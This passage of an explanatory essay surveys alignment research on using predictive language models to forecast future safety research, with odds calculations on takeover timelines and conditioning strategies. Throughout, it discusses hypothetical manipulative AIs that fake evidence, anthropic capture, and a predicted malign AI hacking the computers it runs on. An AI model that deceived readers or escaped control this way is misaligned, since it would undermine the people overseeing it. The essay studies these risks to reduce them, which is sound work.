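The endorsements nearly eliminated the possibility of fiction, as the user wanted. They also raised the probability of a manipulative AI from 5% to 36%, because an AI that can fake a textbook can also fake the endorsements. In this example, a genuine report and a manipulative AI remain about equally likely throughout, and evidence that both would supply can't distinguish between them.

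A model that mistakes a prompt for fiction deprives the user of a useful answer, but the mistake isn't dangerous in itself. Hubinger and colleagues expect AI companies to fix models that merely extend their prompts, since such models are useless for almost everything. The companies have less commercial reason to care whether an impressive answer predicts what a human would write or what an AI would write.

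An AI can also be the most likely author without manipulating anyone. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which in 1990 probably came from outstanding humans but by 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. The better AI systems become at research, the more a request for excellent research resembles a request for AI-written work. The consequences depend on whether that AI is trustworthy. Friendly AIs could have the same motive as hostile ones to put their work where predictors will find it, but *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* leaves open how much this would help.

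### People who notice, and simulated data

People in the predicted world can also notice its unlikely events and draw conclusions from them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes its decisions by having a model predict interviews with Bill Gates. After enough questions about the company, the predicted Gates might realize that somebody is using his answers to run it, and infer that he is in a simulation. It is unclear how he would react.

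Predicted people can believe they live in a simulation without causing harm. Some real people believe this, and an accurate prediction should include them. Problems begin when the predicted people have evidence that real people lack and start trying to influence whoever is outside the simulation. A condition that is rare in reality but common in simulations gives them such evidence. The predictor might avoid this by portraying people who overlook every oddity, but such people are a poor model of researchers, and Hubinger and colleagues suspect that portraying them would make it hard to keep the rest of the prediction accurate.

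The predictor could also apply the idea to itself and infer that its training data come from a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues call this danger anthropic capture. The kind of manipulative AI discussed above has to act through events in the predicted world, whereas whoever runs a simulation can change anything in it at any moment. A predictor that treats its data as simulated may therefore predict that the world will suddenly change in whatever way the simulation's operators want. A future AI could run many simulations of the predictor to influence its output.

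A predictor could come to take the simulation hypothesis seriously in two ways. It may give the hypothesis a high prior, in which case the prompt hardly matters, or the user may condition on something unlikely. Suppose the user conditions on a lucky result from a truly random number generator. No AI inside the world can control the result, but the operators of a simulation can. If the predictor gives a one-in-a-million prior to a simulation whose operators would certainly produce the result, conditioning on a result that had a 0.01% chance of occurring randomly raises the simulation's probability to about 1%, and conditioning on a one-in-a-million result raises it to 50%.

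The possibility of a simulation also limits how improbable a condition can safely be, and this limit is harder to relax than the one set by manipulative AI. Asking about an earlier year makes it less likely that a manipulative AI already exists, but data from that year could be simulated just as easily. Adding an observation cannot rule out a simulation either, because the same observation could appear in one.

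How serious the problem is depends on what the model has learned about its "camera". If it has learned to predict one physical process, in which people in this world write web pages and developers collect them, then simulated copies of that process are different cameras, and what they show is irrelevant to its predictions. But if it considers every process that might have generated its data, those processes will include simulations. Hubinger and colleagues hope that training won't lead a model to devote capacity to simulations. They think researchers would probably need tools for inspecting the model's internals to be confident of this.

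This idea has a precursor in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this method might be open to manipulation. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that a very short program can specify a universe with simple laws in which intelligent agents eventually arise. The method therefore gives weight to predictions that such agents can influence.

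Opinions on the argument differ. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* reports that it never made sense to its author, for a simple reason that later discussion had not mentioned. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives it some credence, because Solomonoff induction does not model itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts, but has many reservations. Even if the argument is right about Solomonoff induction, it would not automatically apply to a language model, which learns from a finite amount of text and does not try every program. Lucassen and Hubinger leave the issue out of their calculation by assuming that the predictor cannot consider such hypotheses.

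### Are million-to-one worlds mostly dangerous?

Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to humanity avoiding an AI takeover, and someone alters its internals so that it predicts only worlds without one. This removes the problem of faked evidence, but Johnswentworth argues that the result would still disappoint. At such odds, the remaining worlds are mostly bizarre ones in which a nuclear war or an asteroid destroyed civilization, aliens intervened, or time travel turned out to be possible. Almost none contain researchers working in peace for decades. Some of these worlds are dangerous to ask about, and others are useless because a destroyed civilization produces no blog posts to predict.

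If catastrophes and other oddities have a combined probability of one in a million, and decades of peaceful research have a probability of one in a hundred million, then peaceful research makes up about 1% of the worlds without a takeover. Johnswentworth concludes that the user would have to specify the world in much more detail than "AI doesn't take over".

The 2022 post *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* states the general principle that conditions sort outcomes by likelihood, not optimality. A request for a lot of paperclips therefore returns the most likely way for someone to have them, not the most efficient way to make them. Likewise, a user who asks for no takeover gets the most likely ways to avoid one, which may not be good.

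The inference depends on how pessimistic the model is. If it gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance, the same one-in-a-million oddities account for only about 0.003% of the worlds without a takeover. The rest would have to come from less exotic causes, such as technical success or effective regulation. A 5-bit condition (1 in 32) therefore leads to very different inferences from a 20-bit one (about 1 in a million).

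A commenter under *Conditioning Generative Models*, the post with the textbook from the year 4000, argued that when a future is very unlikely given the present as we know it, more of its probability tends to come from other pasts. Some of these pasts are safe, but the commenter would not be surprised if they were "almost always dangerous". In the example of a world that has outlawed simulations, Jermyn had suggested that the most likely reason might be a powerful religion that distrusts computers. The commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a few years earlier and was putting the world through strange routines so that someone would simulate it.

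The commenter cited the malign Solomonoff prior in support. The reply was that a language model gets its prior from an enormous amount of text about the world, and that there was no reason to expect this prior to favor short descriptions. The reply also raised the question of why the AI's strange routines should be more likely than people happening to do something strange.

In the formula with s, the AI is the better explanation only if (1 − n)s exceeds nc. The commenter is right that hidden facts about the past matter more when c is small. But an AI that wants someone to simulate it has countless strange routines to choose from, and it gains from this one only if it expects somebody to ask about a world without simulations. That expectation may be reasonable for a condition that alignment researchers discuss in public, but it's much less reasonable for an arbitrary one. "Almost always dangerous"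 is therefore too strong a claim about unlikely worlds in general.

Hubinger and colleagues give one reason why predictions might not become stranger without limit. A model asked for extraordinary alignment research in the present could infer that the world differs in other, unstated ways, and that the field is simply further along. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a world where alignment research is decades ahead, and such a world would produce the requested paper one time in ten. Then the paper has a probability of at least one in ten thousand, however unlikely it is in the world the training data describe. This keeps c from falling further, which limits how much a more exotic explanation can gain.

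### Do real models reason this way?

The evidence in Hubinger and colleagues' paper is a few outputs from GPT-3.5 models. Given the title "The future of AI" at temperature zero, text-davinci-002 wrote several general paragraphs about jobs and society. When the researchers then added "This article was written by", it continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words right after the title, before any of the article, it named someone called Sophia. They suggest that by the end of the article the model had inferred from its own text that the author was probably an AI.

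That would be a correct inference from an observation to a hidden author, since an AI had written the article. But Hubinger and colleagues list several other explanations. Post-training might have inclined the model to call itself an AI. A line about authorship at the end of an article might also be typical of articles by AIs, whatever their content. When the researchers reran the prompt later, they got different outputs, even at temperature zero. And the article was ordinary, so the result doesn't show how a model responds to an improbable condition or whether it would infer a manipulative AI from one.

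The experiments on implanting false facts come closer to testing the odds calculation. Sutradhar and Roger's model tended to attribute a future AI pause to the prompt, as one would expect from a predictor that assigns a higher probability to "somebody wrote this in a prompt" than to "this happened". Slocum and colleagues' models resisted facts that contradicted basic knowledge. Both results fit the idea that models weigh a claim's plausibility against other explanations for it, although the models had been trained to change what they accept. Neither experiment measured whether the probability of a hidden AI rises as a condition becomes less likely, as the odds calculation specifically predicts.

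## How far into the future can one ask?

The odds calculation uses a single figure for the chance of a manipulative AI. When a prompt includes a date, that chance depends on how far away the date is, and so does the chance that people produce what the user wants. Human researchers are very unlikely to publish a full solution to alignment next year. They are more likely to have done so by 2050, but by then somebody may also have built an AI that controls what everyone else reads.

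### Two effects of a later date

Here is an example with invented figures. A predictor gives a 0.1% chance that an AI already controls the world, and a 5% chance in each later year that one takes control if none has done so yet. The chance of AI control by year t is then

P(AI control by year t) = 1 − 0.999 × 0.95^t

If no AI takes control, the probability that people reach the result the user asks for is 0.1% within one year, 5% within five, 20% within ten and 40% within 25. The last two columns of the table give the risk that the predicted result comes from an AI that has taken control, depending on how often such an AI would fake it.

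| Horizon (illustrative) | AI control by then | People reach the result without AI control | Risk if the AI always fakes the result | Risk if it does so 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 35% |
| 5 years | 23% | 5% | 85% | 5.5% |
| 10 years | 40% | 20% | 77% | 3% |
| 25 years | 72% | 40% | 87% | 6% |

A later date lowers the risk as long as the chance of human success grows by a larger factor than the odds of AI control. From year 1 to year 5, the chance of human success grows 50-fold, while the odds of AI control grow only five- or sixfold. From year 10 to year 25, the chance of success doubles, but the odds of control almost quadruple. Ten years out is therefore the safest of these four dates.

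How often a controlling AI fakes the result doesn't affect which date is safest, because it multiplies the odds in every row by the same factor. It does affect whether that date is safe enough to use, since it can make the difference between a 3% risk and a 77% one. In practice, the factor may grow with the horizon, because an AI in 2050 could look up what people were asking predictors for in 2026, while an AI today would have to guess.

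Hubinger and colleagues note that as a user asks about later dates, the predictor attributes more plausible conditions to an AI. In the example, with an AI that always fakes the result, a request for next year goes wrong more often than not if people have less than about a 5% chance of fulfilling it. That threshold rises to 29% at five years and 67% at ten. At 25 years, AI control is more likely than not, so no request is safe by this standard.

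If a user specifies only a date and not a result, only one of the two effects applies. A forum post dated next year is unsurprising whether humans or AIs are in control, so the date adds no evidence of AI involvement. The risk is then at most the chance of AI control in the second column, and a nearer date is always safer. At one year, demanding the result as well raises the risk from 5% to 98%.

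### Asking for the next five years

In 2022, Jermyn proposed a prompt that specifies the future only by its date. It would ask for a copy of the Alignment Forum from five years ahead, giving today's researchers a five-year lead. He thought the chance of getting an AI's work this way was small, and anyone who found five years too long could choose a nearer date.

The user could add mild conditions, such as researchers spending more time on what now seems the most important part of the problem. Jermyn would also ask what the predicted researchers, looking back after five years, wish they had worked on instead. Even a reader who disagreed with the answer could learn about a research program's pitfalls without spending five years on it.

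Johnswentworth also thinks nearer dates are safer, and would rather prompt for a post of his own from 2025 than for one from 2050. In his view, the model must generalize far enough beyond its training data to produce ideas that nobody has had yet. But if it generalizes too well, and AI is in fact going to take over before 2050, it will predict the takeover and return a post by a superhuman AI pretending to be him. He says nobody knows how wide the range between too little and too much generalization is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

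Readers can recognize when a model generalizes too little, because it returns familiar ideas under a new date. Generalizing too far is harder to notice, because the model then returns the work of an AI that has strong reasons to make that work look human.

If a sufficiently capable model arrived next month and nobody could delay its release, johnswentworth would first ask it about a date not far ahead and read the results for warnings or better plans before asking about later dates. This assumes that the early results are safe to read. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading what a predictor expects a malign superintelligence to write is always fatal, in which case a user who asked about a date too far ahead could not recover from the mistake.

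### Feeding the research back in

Five years of research may not be enough if alignment needs decades of work in which each result builds on the last. The user could instead proceed in steps by asking the model to predict the forum five years ahead, putting that research into a new prompt as though it existed today, and asking for another five years.

Jermyn considered this and thought it would almost guarantee that a powerful AI was involved. Five years of research normally appears over five years, but in the second prompt it appears overnight. Suppose people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it that fast. If the prior probability that a powerful AI is involved is 0.1%, and such an AI would always fake the result, that probability rises to about 91%. The third prompt has to describe ten years of research appearing overnight, which people would be even less likely to produce.

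Hubinger and colleagues point out that this can't continue forever. At some point the predictor should correctly conclude that a predictor like itself produced the research. They still consider that conclusion dangerous, because the predictor may not expect the most likely such model to be aligned.

A commenter under johnswentworth's post described a version that holds the date almost fixed. The predicted researcher repeatedly wakes up at the same moment, with a written record of all the earlier work but no memory of doing it. Little time passes in the predicted world, so a later takeover can't affect the work. The commenter would also have the model occasionally consult the real researcher to check that its predictions are still accurate.

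This deals with the risk from later dates, but the predictor still has to infer where the record came from. The record might be less unusual if the real researcher had regularly worked from files written by a predictor, because such files would then be ordinary. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that stringing runs together might be worth the risk if long stretches of uninterrupted work are important enough, but they leave open how to do it safely.

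Acting on a prediction in the real world causes a milder form of the same problem. Every unusual thing people do on a predictor's advice makes the world look a little stranger, which slightly raises the probability that the next predictor assigns to a manipulative AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a few actions with broad effects to many with narrow ones.

### Parallel runs

If the problem divides into parts, a user can run many short predictions side by side. None of them has to include the results of another, so the improbability doesn't compound.

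Splitting a condition across separate runs can greatly reduce the risk. With a 0.1% prior and an AI that always fakes the result, a condition with a 1% probability carries a 9% risk. If the condition consists of two independent parts, each with a 10% probability, a run for one part carries a risk of about 1%, so two separate runs carry a combined risk of about 2%. In Lucassen and Hubinger's model, separate runs are best for plans that are unlikely to work, a single run is best for somewhat better plans, and good plans are best carried out without using the predictor.

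However, every additional run is another chance to get an AI's work. If each run independently has probability p of returning such work, the user can expect it about once in every 1/p runs. At the rates in the table's last column, that is about one in 18 runs at a horizon of five years and one in 31 at ten years. A user who makes that many runs has an almost two in three chance of getting an AI's work at least once. This chance grows more slowly with the number of runs if the runs tend to go wrong together.

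Hubinger and colleagues also consider comparing several similar runs and taking the majority answer. This helps only if a single bad run does no harm, and they are not confident of that. For example, a model that predicts a malign AI might predict that the AI tries to hack the computers it is running on.

Parallel runs also can't replace work that has to happen in order. Jermyn observed that they suit broad problems, but that deep ones may need a lot of sequential research.

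### Does it only work if the future is already safe?

Hubinger and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own method. Predicting the future is safe only if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it. The method would then succeed only where people were going to be fine anyway, and would not reduce the overall risk.

This objection is weaker for predictions about the near future. A world heading for an AI takeover in 2045 can still contain five years of honest research. In the illustrative table, 77% of futures are free of AI control after five years, but only 28% are after 25 years. In the 49% that make up the difference, an AI takes control between those two dates. A five-year prediction from those futures would be safe, even though the futures themselves are not. The objection would hold in full only if the takeover came before the research was done.

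Lucassen and Hubinger reply that a prediction lets people trade the risk that somebody else builds a dangerous AI first, or that a drastic plan backfires, for the risk that the prediction is manipulated. If a plan has probability c of working, and people predict a world in which it worked and copy the result instead of carrying it out, the odds calculation gives their chance of success as nc / (nc + 1 − n), where n is again the prior probability of no manipulative AI. This is higher than c whenever c is below 2 − 1/n. If n is 99.9% and the plan has a 10% chance of working, predicting its success gives a 99% chance of obtaining the result. If n is 50%, carrying out the same plan is better, since predicting its success gives only a 9% chance.

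In their example of running out of time, a plan takes 35 years on average to solve alignment, while dangerous AI arrives after 25 years on average. Each date has a standard deviation of five years. If the two are independent, the plan finishes first about 8% of the time. If predictions sped it up by ten years, that would rise to 50%, so the speed-up would be worth having even at an 84% risk of a manipulated prediction.

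This comparison treats running out of time as no better than being manipulated, but waiting looks better when people can fail and try again. In the five-year row of the table, with an AI that always fakes the result, asking for the result returns genuine research about 15% of the time, while waiting five years produces it only about 4% of the time. But waiting leaves a 73% chance that no AI has taken control and the work can continue, while asking gives an 85% chance of a manipulated answer.

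The predicted researchers also have an easier task than real ones, because they only have to write the solution down, whether or not their own world uses it. But Lucassen and Hubinger note that only text carries over to our world. A political victory in the predicted world doesn't help ours, and neither does the skill of the people who worked there.

### Predictions that change what they predict

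A forecast can change the future it describes, because people read it and act on it. If a model predicts next year's price of a share and investors trade on the prediction, the prediction becomes one of the causes of the price. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prediction of a decline that causes a sell-off and so comes true.

A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Writing f(p) for the real chance of a crash once investors have read a forecast of p, a fixed point is any p for which

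f(p) = p

When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose that if the forecast probability of a crash is above 50%, investors sell and a crash follows 95% of the time, while otherwise a crash happens 10% of the time. Then forecasts of 95% and 10% are both accurate.

If the model picks the forecast that will score best, it picks the 95% forecast of a crash. The usual measure of a language model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average error is 0.29 bits for the 95% forecast and 0.47 bits for the 10% forecast, because a 95% chance of a crash is closer to certainty than a 10% chance. A model that chose its forecasts this way would push the world towards outcomes that are more predictable but not necessarily better, since, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

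People might refuse to act on a forecast that leads to a terrible outcome, but they may still act on it if the outcome looks good to them. Even an obviously bad outcome can be self-fulfilling. Every investor would prefer that the price didn't fall, but anyone who expects a fall is better off selling, and that selling pushes the price down.

It isn't clear that a language model would reason this way. Its own predictions never influenced its training data, so training neither rewarded nor penalized it for taking their effects into account. The data also contain many examples of people reasoning about how forecasts will change events, and a model could learn to do the same.

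A commenter told johnswentworth that a future model, GPT-12, would shape most of the future it was asked to predict. If the model doubles humanity's chance of success, the commenter argued, success is the only fixed point. Strictly, certain failure is also a fixed point, because twice zero is zero, but any forecast above zero would keep doubling until it reached certain success. Johnswentworth agreed that the problem was real and said he had deliberately left it out of his post.

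A self-consistent prediction, meaning one that accounts for the effects of people reading it, would tend to leave out the ideas most useful for research. Suppose a model predicts an important post from 2030 and people read it in 2026. By 2030 the idea would be four years old, and nobody would post it as new. To get such ideas, the user needs a model that predicts what 2030 would have looked like if nobody had read the prediction.

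One way to ask about a future that the model's output doesn't influence is to have people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then to condition on that result. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model may treat that result as evidence that an AI tampered with the generator, and that other models may predict the output and so influence people who never saw it. A user would probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI.

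Another way is to train a predictor that never considers the effects of its own predictions, a property that Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness. They find it hard to define because a prediction can have effects in many ways, such as influencing other predictions by changing which questions people ask next. It is unclear whether ordinary training would produce such a predictor.

### The view from 2026

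Counted from 2022, Jermyn's five years end in 2027. The news since 2022 bears on who would be writing a forum post in 2030, but it doesn't separate whether AIs write the text from whether they are in charge. An AI can write a text while people remain in charge. An AI in charge can also get people to write what it wants, which Hubinger and colleagues mention as a reason why removing AI-written text from the training data might not make a predictor safe.

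AI does much more of the work than it did in 2022. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the situation at Anthropic in June 2026. It also reports a test of Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched a human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

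IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. It led less than 1% of the work in February. By August it was at least an active collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

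These figures show that AI is writing more, while people still direct the work. Human supervision is limited, though. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. We would also expect AI to do an unusually large share of the work at Anthropic, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much of a public forum AI writes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the figures would probably change if AI companies agreed to slow down.

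More AI-written work doesn't always mean faster progress. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true if the speed-up is very recent, or if the lab can release models more often without making faster progress overall.

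Forecasts have moved quickly. In August, the AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts of AI progress, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its forecasts hadn't changed much. METR, which evaluates AI systems, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

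In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) moved their forecasts much earlier. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

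None of this is a forecast that AI will take control. Paul Christiano, whose diamond-and-camera report supplied the analogy for what a predictor sees, comes closer to making one. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to the METR report, quotes him as seeing a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. It also has a section on the many sceptics.

A predictor that gave substantial weight to the shorter forecasts would use a yearly chance of AI control above the table's 5%. At 25% a year, with an AI that fakes the result 1% of the time, the risks at one, five, ten and 25 years become 77%, 39%, 46% and 97%. The safest of the four dates moves from ten years to five and is much less safe than before. But AI under human direction speeds up honest research. If that raised the chance of reaching the result within five years from 5% to 20%, the five-year risk would fall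 from 39% to 14%.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained on this news assigns a 10% chance that a post from 2030 has a human author and a 60% chance that its author is an AI directed by people, both in a world where people are in charge. It assigns a 30% chance that the author is an AI in control. The user then asks for an exceptional piece of research, which a human author would produce 1% of the time and either kind of AI 10% of the time. The probability of a human author drops to about 1%, while that of a directed AI rises to 66% and that of a controlling AI to 33%.

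Asking for better work has made a human author very unlikely, but it has hardly changed the relative odds of the two kinds of AI. Most of the predicted posts would come from an AI that answers to people, which is better than one in control but not what Jermyn or johnswentworth had in mind. Whether such a post is safe to use depends on whether the people of 2030 had made their AI trustworthy, which is close to the question the user wanted the research to answer.

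The inference also depends on when the training data end. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026, so its training data include few or none of the figures Anthropic published in September or the forecasts from November. A model trained on data through the end of the year will have been trained on both, and might attribute the same post from 2030 to a different kind of author.

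## Is it safer to ask about a different present?

If a user dates a prompt 2050, the predicted world includes whatever AI the predictor predicts will exist by then. To get many years of research without many years of AI progress, the user can instead describe a world in which something has held AI back. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys the chip factories, a breakdown in international relations that damages supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing, a catastrophic solar flare or a nuclear war. The event only has to slow AI in the predicted world and not have too low a probability under the predictor.

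If the event is genuine, people in the predicted world are less likely to build a dangerous AI afterwards. But conditioning on any unlikely event also raises the probability that an AI was already in control and faked it. The condition therefore makes the prediction safer only if it lowers the later risk by more than it raises the risk that the event was faked.

### The break-even point

Suppose a predictor assigns a 40% chance to AI control within 20 years when the user adds no condition (all numbers here are invented). The user then conditions on reports that the world has permanently lost its advanced chip factories. If the loss is real, the chance that somebody builds such an AI within 20 years falls to 2%. The predictor also assigns a 0.1% prior probability that a manipulative AI already exists and would certainly fake the loss.

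If the reports have a 1% chance of appearing without a manipulative AI, the odds formula raises the probability that one already exists from 0.1% to 9.1%. In the other 90.9% of cases the factories really are gone, and a later AI takes control 2% of the time. The total risk is

0.091 + 0.909 × 0.02 ≈ 11%

That is much lower than 40%. But if the reports have only a 0.01% chance of appearing without a manipulative AI, the same calculation gives 91%, and the user would have been safer with no condition. The two options are equally risky when the chance is about 0.16%.

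In general, let m be the prior for an existing manipulative AI, r the risk without the condition and r′ the later risk if the event is genuine. A condition lowers the total risk only if its probability c, in a world without a manipulative AI, satisfies

c > m / (1 − m) × (1 − r) / (r − r′)

Raising the prior from 0.1% to 1% raises the threshold tenfold, from 0.16% to 1.6%, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that the prior could be quite high by the time anyone has built such a powerful predictor. But the threshold falls a hundredfold if an AI would fake this particular event only one time in a hundred. An AI that hopes to influence readers may have little reason to pretend that the chip factories are gone.

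Conditioning on a disaster is also more worthwhile over long horizons, where there is more risk to remove. If the unconditioned risk is 10% over five years and the loss of chipmaking cuts it to 0.5%, that loss must have a probability of almost 1% to be worth using.

### Comparing the proposed worlds

The table applies the same calculation to five proposals, again with invented probabilities and an AI that always fakes the event. The figures cover 20 years, except in the last row, where the predicted research takes 2,000 years.

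| Condition | Chance without a manipulative AI | Later AI risk if genuine | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 40% |
| The US bans exports of chip designs | 10% | 35% | 36% |
| A much larger research effort | 5% | 40% | 41% |
| Chipmaking stops | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Nuclear war, after which alignment research continues | 0.1% | 1% | 51% |
| A lasting ban on machine learning from 2000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

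Jermyn proposes conditioning on a US ban on exporting machine learning chip designs. American companies design most of these chips, but factories abroad make them, so the ban would delay production for a few years while new factories were built in the US. Jermyn considers this a mild condition because the US has a long history of protectionism and could easily call chips a matter of national security. The benefit is also mild, because postponing dangerous AI by a few years makes a somewhat longer horizon safe but barely changes the risk over 20 years.

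Losing the chip factories would reduce the risk much more, if the loss lasts. People would start rebuilding after an earthquake, and the chips already in data centers would keep running. A single disaster might therefore be fairly likely but not reduce the risk to 2%, while a 20-year halt would do so but is much less likely. A user has to estimate both the probability of an event and the risk that would remain after that same event.

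The most drastic condition Hubinger and colleagues suggest is a nuclear war that sets civilization back a long way but leaves enough safety researchers to continue their work for many years without anyone building a dangerous AI. They describe nuclear war as "not that unlikely", but the user also needs the survivors to include alignment researchers with the means and desire to study machines that nobody can build any more. Those researchers must then publish their work where the predictor's "camera" would capture it. Each requirement makes the condition less probable, which is why the table lists it at 0.1%, on the wrong side of the break-even point.

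A larger research effort works differently because it doesn't hold AI back. Lucassen and Hubinger give the example of the whole world suddenly agreeing that alignment is extremely important, followed by a paper reviewing the first ten years of the resulting project. Over a fixed 20 years, this slightly increases the risk. But if the larger effort does 20 years of work in five, the user can choose the nearer date. With a 10% risk over five years, the total comes to about 12%, almost as low as for the loss of chipmaking, and the predicted researchers still have working computers. Redirecting existing researchers to a neglected problem is a smaller and more plausible change, but it produces less.

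The last row is Jermyn's "patient research" world, the one with the textbook from the year 4000. *Conditioning Generative Models* specifies that humanity bans machine learning research in 2000, spends 2% of GDP on alignment, makes chips that run only signed software, and regulates software that performs optimization as strictly as software on aircraft. People sometimes break the ban, but no violation leads to human-level AI. These conditions last for 2,000 years.

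If the world in the prompt were real, the risk from AI would be close to zero. But no government or treaty has lasted 2,000 years, and the chance that this one would is probably less than one in a million. Jermyn accepts that the world is improbable, but he thinks this is because we don't know how to describe probable worlds in any detail, not because alignment is necessarily hard to solve.

As a safeguard, Jermyn proposes sampling several textbooks from slightly different scenarios, comparing them, and running their proofs through checkers the user has built. This should expose researchers who were merely confused, but it protects less well if an AI wrote all the textbooks, since the AI could make them agree. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that we don't know how to verify most of what we would want from a powerful AI, and that any checker is likely to have flaws.

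One commenter pointed out that the predicted researchers would probably want to run predictors too. Forbidding this makes the world even stranger. Another commenter preferred to ask only about worlds that are reasonably probable given the current state of ours, which would rule this one out.

### Slowing AI first

Jermyn later proposed a more gradual route to a long period of research. The user first postpones advanced AI with a mild condition such as the export ban, then steers society towards not wanting AI, and finally asks for thousands of years of research. For the second step, he imagines a religion that finds dignity only in the products of human work and turns people's ambitions from AI to exploring space.

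He insists that the user make AI very unlikely before introducing a series of unlikely changes in human values. If the user starts with the value changes, the best explanation for them may be an AI that is manipulating everybody. Making AI very unlikely first weakens that explanation.

The chipmaking example shows how much the order helps. Suppose the religion has a 5% chance of prevailing within 20 years, and that any AI in control by then would fake its rise. Conditioning on the religion alone raises the risk from 40% to 93%. If the user first conditions on the loss of chipmaking, which has a 1% chance of happening, the risk is 71%. With a first step that has the same effect but a 10% chance of happening, the risk is 38%.

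Slowing AI first reduces the risk only from AIs built later. It doesn't reduce the risk from an AI that existed from the start, and that risk grows with every unlikely condition the user adds. In the 71% case, such an AI accounts for more than four-fifths of the risk. The condition that slows AI therefore has to be effective but not too unlikely.

Jermyn would explore the changes a month at a time, looking for a likely path away from AI. Small steps make each change look natural, but the probabilities of the steps still multiply. If a user picks a favorable continuation every month for five years, and each has a 90% chance, the user has imposed a condition with a probability of about 0.2%.

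### Histories that contradict the training data

The calculation so far assumes that the predictor works out the consequences of whatever history it is given, but Jermyn doubts that real models will. If a user specifies conditions that should have prevented the industrial revolution, the model might still mention airplanes in the later text because they appear so often in its training data. It would then be describing an improbable mixture of two histories, and it is hard to predict what else that mixture would contain.

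His remedy is to condition only on events after the training data end. If a model was trained through mid-2026, a report of an earthquake in 2027 doesn't contradict its training data, but a report of a ban that began in 2000 would. Under this rule, the user can ask about most of the worlds in the table only as changes that are about to begin, and the model has to predict some years ahead before those changes have much effect.

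The user could also end the training data earlier. If a model is trained only on text from before 2010, nothing in its data contradicts a ban on machine learning in 2011. Hubinger and colleagues add that a predictor asked about the past should assign a lower probability to a manipulative AI already existing. If that prior is 0.001% for 2010 instead of 0.1%, the break-even probability in the chipmaking example falls from 0.16% to 0.0016%, so the user can ask about much stranger conditions. The model's answers also can't change the events they describe, as long as the model correctly infers that it isn't running in the past itself.

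Lucassen and Hubinger would use hindsight to choose what to ask an older model. Five years after the model's training data ends, people may know that one research agenda failed and that another would have succeeded. They could then ask the model for a history in which the field chose the better agenda. Ideally, the original choice would have depended on chance details. This history may still be unlikely, since the field would have had to choose well without hindsight.

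This approach has several drawbacks. Hubinger and colleagues would predict only up to the present, so a model with data through 2010 could supply at most 16 years of research. Those years have already happened, so the model could produce new research only by predicting a different history. Language models also need enormous amounts of text, and it may not be possible to build a capable one from old text alone.

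If developers train a model on recent data but ask it about an earlier year, they face Jermyn's difficulty again. A model trained on data about 2020 may treat a report of a nuclear war that year as fiction, or infer that a superintelligence has tampered with the past.

Even if a model is trained only on old text, its existence is evidence about what came later, because somebody built it. It might also draw conclusions from its size and design. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it could treat its existence as fixed, so that every history it predicts, even one with a ban on AI, ends with people building it. The user would then be asking the model to predict itself, which is one of the problems that asking about the past was supposed to avoid.

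### Asking for trustworthy AI instead of no AI

A user may not need to exclude all AI from the predicted world if the AI there is aligned. The user could condition on every major developer adopting the method that looks safest, such as whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a human brain in software.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that asking about a different present could be useful even to someone who already knows a safe method and could use it directly, because the predicted world could have things that ours lacks, like better coordination between companies and much more adversarial testing. But the user still has to know which method to ask for, and the researchers don't think anyone has a good enough idea of how to align powerful agents for this to work as the main plan.

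They find it more promising as a backstop. A user trying to exclude AI could add the condition that, if anyone did build one, the consensus would favor a relatively safe method. But in the chipmaking example, about nine of the 11 percentage points come from the possibility that an AI already exists and can fake the consensus along with everything else, so the backstop applies only to the other two.

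### Ignoring the prediction at random

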